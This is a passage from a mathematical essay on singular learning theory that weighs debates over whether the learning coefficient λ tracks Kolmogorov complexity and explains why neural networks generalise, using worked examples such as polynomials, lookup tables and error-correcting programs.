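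The remaining step links c(f) to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes f. Erdil gives an informal argument in each direction. If many settings compute f, someone who already has the architecture needs few extra bits to specify f. Conversely, if f has a short program and the architecture is flexible enough, a few of the N bits are enough to implement f. The other bits can then vary freely, so many settings compute f.

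### What a large count proves

The argument from many settings to a short program is easy to make exact. Write ℓ(f) for the Kolmogorov complexity of f. A program can run through all 2^N settings, work out which function each one computes on a finite set of inputs, and assign shorter code words to functions with larger shares. A standard construction gives f a code word of at most c(f) + 1 bits, so

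ℓ(f) ≤ c(f) + ℓ(architecture) + constant.

A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* derives much the same bound. If the architecture takes 10,000 bits to describe, a function whose shortest program is a million bits long can have a share of at most about 2^(−990,000).

The opposite direction has no such proof. The bound limits the share of settings that compute any one complex function, but there are so many complex functions that together they can take up nearly all the settings. If every setting computes a different function, each function has the same share, 2^(−N), and simple functions have no advantage. Bayesian learning from a few examples would then pick at random among the functions that fit, and most of those are complex. Erdil accepts that the clean version of the theory fails for such a one-to-one architecture.

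To explain generalisation, we therefore also have to assume that simple functions get large shares. Whether they do depends on the architecture. The commenter who derived the bound points out that polynomial models also satisfy the bound, and that a feed-forward network cannot easily express some functions that a short loop computes.

### From the count to the learning coefficient

When a model's parameters are continuous, the share of parameter settings that compute exactly f is usually zero. If we allow a tolerance ε, the share becomes the prior-weighted volume V(ε), and the complexity becomes −log₂V(ε), the number of bits discussed earlier. Halving a small tolerance adds about λ bits, but the total also depends on the prefactor in V(ε).

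In a reply to Skalse, Murfet distinguishes Kolmogorov complexity from λ. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to write down a program from scratch, while λ measures the information needed to refine a parameter that is already almost right, inside a given model. Murfet expects the two to be related but does not equate them.

The commenter with the bound was unsure how to convert the volume of an oddly shaped region into bits. Specifying some point in a hundred scattered 1 × 1 squares takes as many bits as specifying one in a single 10 × 10 square, if the sender and the receiver share a long list of random points. The first point inside the region typically comes at around position 1/V(ε) in the list, whatever the region's shape, and writing down that position takes about log₂(1/V(ε)) bits. A low λ therefore means that extra precision takes few additional bits for someone who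 already has the architecture.

A commenter on Erdil's post objects that the count also depends on how the computer stores numbers. The standard 32-bit format has as many values between ¼ and ½ as between ½ and 1, and the same number in each further halving. About 92% of its values between −1 and 1 lie within 0.001 of zero, compared with 0.1% of an evenly spaced grid. Counting these values amounts to using a prior density proportional to 1/|w|, which is infinite at zero, so the volume theorem doesn't apply. Erdil's count therefore approximates the usual V(ε) only if the settings are evenly spaced.

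Erdil in turn objects to the continuous theory, arguing that if smoothness were essential to generalisation, networks should have performed worse as engineers moved to lower-precision numbers. But with n observations, the posterior depends mainly on the volume of the region where the loss is within about λ/n of its minimum. Rounding makes no difference to the posterior as long as the spacing between representable values is small compared with that region.

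### How much weight the crossing holds

Another commenter on Erdil's post objects that c(f) ranks functions, while singular learning theory also distinguishes between parameters that compute the same function. The commenter uses the running example with a true slope of zero. Every point on the two axes computes the zero function, so c(f) is the same for all of them, but the commenter says the theory favours the point where the axes cross.

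Erdil replies that counting parameter settings also favours the crossing if slopes smaller than some δ are treated as zero. Every setting in a disc of radius about √δ around the crossing then computes the zero function, while elsewhere only those in a thin strip around each axis do. Erdil concludes that the disc holds almost all the settings that compute the zero function.

The learning coefficient cannot settle the matter, because λ is ½ all along the axes and only the multiplicity is higher at the crossing. But the areas are easy to calculate. In the square from −1 to 1, the region |ab| < δ has area 4δ(1 + log(1/δ)). The part of it that lies within distance r of the crossing along each axis has area 4δ(1 + log(r²/δ)), provided r is at least √δ. Its share is therefore

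(1 + log(r²/δ)) / (1 + log(1/δ)).

| δ | Share within r = 0.1 | Share within r = √δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 42% | 13% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 69% | 6.7% |
| 10⁻¹² | 84% | 3.5% |

The posterior does concentrate near the crossing, but only logarithmically. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the square extending 0.1 from the crossing in each direction has 1% of the total area and holds 69% of the region. Its share reaches 99% only at about δ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. Since n observations can distinguish slopes of about 1/√n, even δ = 10⁻⁶ corresponds to about 10¹² observations.

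The share of Erdil's disc shrinks instead of growing. Ignoring constant factors, a grid with spacing s has about δ/s² settings in the disc and about (δ/s²) log(1/δ) in the rest of the region. Erdil's sum for the rest gives √δ/s, which is too small.

Skalse adds that the concentration of near-optimal parameters around a crossing depends on the loss being analytic. For example, the loss min(a², b²) is zero on the same two axes but has a kink where a² = b². Its near-optimal region consists of two strips of constant width, and at small tolerances only about 10% of that region lies within 0.1 of the crossing.

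Erdil also asks why it matters which parameter the posterior prefers when all of them compute the same function. The commenter answers that training stops before reaching an exact minimum. At a distance of 0.1 from the crossing, the slope ab is at most 0.005, while at the same distance from the point (0, 1) it can be about 0.1. The zero function is therefore more robust to parameter errors at the crossing, but it is not simpler there.

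### Skalse's criticism

Skalse wants to explain why a network with 500,000 parameters generalises well from 50,000 images, when a polynomial with as many coefficients would probably do badly. Redundant parameters do not fully explain this, because such networks can often fit random labels too. The networks must therefore be biased towards some of the functions that fit the data. Skalse argues that this bias depends on the prior and on the map from parameters to functions, and that singular learning theory abstracts both away. Its theorem about prediction error shows only that a model does well on the problems that its prior makes likely.

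This criticism is fair for the theorems, which hold for almost any prior and any analytic model, but less so for λ, because its value depends on the excess loss K(w) and therefore on the map from parameters to functions. An explanation within the theory would require showing that a neural network's map gives low coefficients to the functions that occur in practice.

Skalse supports the argument with a degree-four polynomial whose five coefficients are products of one, two, three, four and five parameters, for a total of 15. The only data point is (1, 1), which both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lowest λ although the constant function is simpler.

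The calculation does not support this. With one data point, the loss is proportional to the square of (sum of the coefficients − 1). One of the coefficients is itself a single parameter, so the derivative of the sum with respect to that parameter is always 1, and λ is ½ at every parameter setting that fits the data point.

One can also take either function as the truth and use at least five different inputs, so that all five coefficients have to match. Each coefficient then contributes ½ to λ, which is 5/2 for both functions. Only the multiplicity differs, because a vanishing product of k parameters adds k − 1 to it. The multiplicity is 11 for the function whose coefficient is a single parameter and 7 for the one whose coefficient is a product of five. After a commenter pointed out that the constant function came out ahead, Skalse replied that the parameters had been the wrong way around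 and corrected the example. The correction swaps the multiplicities and leaves λ unchanged. The example can therefore favour x⁴, but only through the log log n term, which differs between the two functions by 4 log log n, or about 10.5 at a million observations.

The general point holds without this example. Murfet grants that there is a model in which the zero function has a higher λ than x². Skalse calls it a "type error" to speak of the λ of a function, because the same function can have a high λ in one architecture and a low one in another.

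### What the replies establish

Murfet's main reply separates two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, when classical criteria such as the BIC penalise every parameter. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from open problems about finite n, SGD and relatively finite variance. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. Murfet considers the theory far from answering that question, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

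Murfet also accepted that readers of popular introductions could conclude that the theory had explained why neural networks succeed. One of those introductions, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, treats complex singularities, fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalisation as equivalent.

Carroll called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to correlate reasonably well in practice. Skalse agreed that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. The remaining dispute is whether the theory explains this correlation or has to assume it.

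Two comments try to derive the correlation from the architecture. In one, a network with four hidden neurons learns data generated by a network with three. The spare neuron can duplicate another or switch off, which lowers λ, as in the earlier examples of Kurumadani's rule. In the other, a ReLU network with one input computes a function made of straight pieces. When two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint can slide along the line without changing the function. Functions with fewer bends therefore leave more parameter directions free.

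Both arguments show that λ tends to be lower for functions that a smaller network of the same kind could compute. This is a real notion of simplicity, and the result is stronger than any that holds for singular models in general. As Skalse points out, explaining good generalisation still requires the assumption that small networks describe the world well. The commenter with the three-neuron example accepts this as an assumption about the data.

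Skalse's contrast between networks and polynomials is also less sharp than it looks. A commenter points out that in many polynomial regression tasks, adding terms beyond the number needed to fit the data exactly keeps improving predictions.

### A lookup table with a low coefficient

Lau and colleagues concede the general point with a model that has a single parameter w,

f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂,

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If f₁ is the truth, an optimal parameter is w = 1. The excess loss near it is proportional to (w − 1)², so λ = ½. If f₂ is the truth, the optimal parameter is w = 0. There the excess loss is proportional to w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16.

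Suppose f₁ and f₂ agree on all the training inputs, so the data do not distinguish between them. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1], 56% of the posterior mass is on parameters with w⁸ below 0.01, which compute almost exactly the lookup table. Only 0.13% is on parameters with w⁸ above 0.99, which compute almost exactly the simple function. The model would therefore generalise badly if f₁ were the true function.

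The lookup table needs few bits here only because the definition of the model already contains it. In the bound on ℓ(f), the table's bits are part of the architecture's description. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the parameters of real networks behave more like source code, where a more complicated function takes more text to write. The bound supports this for volume, since an architecture with a short description cannot give a large volume to a long random table.

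It does not settle the matter for λ. Take a regular model with d parameters and compute each of them from a weight w between −100 and 100 by the formula

g(w) = w − sin(2πw)/(2π).

This function always increases, so each distribution still corresponds to only one parameter value. But g is flat at every whole number k, and near k, g(w) − k is proportional to (w − k)³. A quadratic loss becomes a sixth power there, so λ falls from d/2 to d/6.

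A function with random whole numbers for its weights therefore has λ = d/6, although it takes about 7.7 bits per weight to describe. If all the weights are ½, the description is very short, but λ is d/2 because g is not flat at ½. The architecture needs only one extra line of code, so λ can fail to rank functions by simplicity even when the architecture has a short description. The volume still obeys the bound. Near-optimal values of each weight fill less than 1/200 of its range, so locating them takes at least 7.6 bits per weight.

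Nobody designs networks this way, but the order was also unclear in Cullen and colleagues' earlier formulas for modular addition. Scherlis and Belrose's poisoned image classifier fits the link to simplicity better, since it generalised worse and had the smaller volume.

### Short programs and robust programs

In *Simple versus Short* (2024), Murfet asks what λ measures when the parameters really are source code. The model is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads a program's code and runs it. To make the parameters continuous, Murfet lets the machine misread each symbol of the code with some probability. These probabilities are the parameters, and an ordinary program is the point where all of them are zero.

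A symbol that has no effect on the output adds nothing to λ, which agrees with the usual idea that shorter programs are simpler. A symbol that does affect the output adds at most ½, and less if the program can recover from misreading it, because small error probabilities then hardly affect the output.

Suppose a program has 100 symbols, each misread with a small probability h_i, and a single misreading makes the output wrong. The probability of a wrong output is then about h₁ + ⋯ + h₁₀₀. If the excess loss is proportional to the square of this probability, keeping it below ε requires every h_i to be below about √ε, so the volume scales as ε⁵⁰ and λ = 50.

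Suppose the program now runs three times and takes a majority vote. The output is wrong only if at least two runs fail, and the probability of that is proportional to the square of the sum. The loss is then proportional to the fourth power, so the 100 symbols contribute only 25 to λ. If the instructions for the vote take another 20 symbols that the vote doesn't protect, they add 10. The longer program has λ = 35, compared with 50 for the shorter one, although both compute the same function.

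The posterior can therefore prefer a longer and slower program to a short one that makes the same predictions. Murfet concludes that one should not presume a basic link between the simplicity bias of Bayesian learning in neural networks and any simple notion of description length. The rounding experiment in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* does not establish that link either, because a network that tolerates rounding errors needs less precision whether or not its function has a short program.

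It is not known whether neural network training favours error correction in this way. Murfet suggests looking at "backup heads", components of language models that take over when other components fail.
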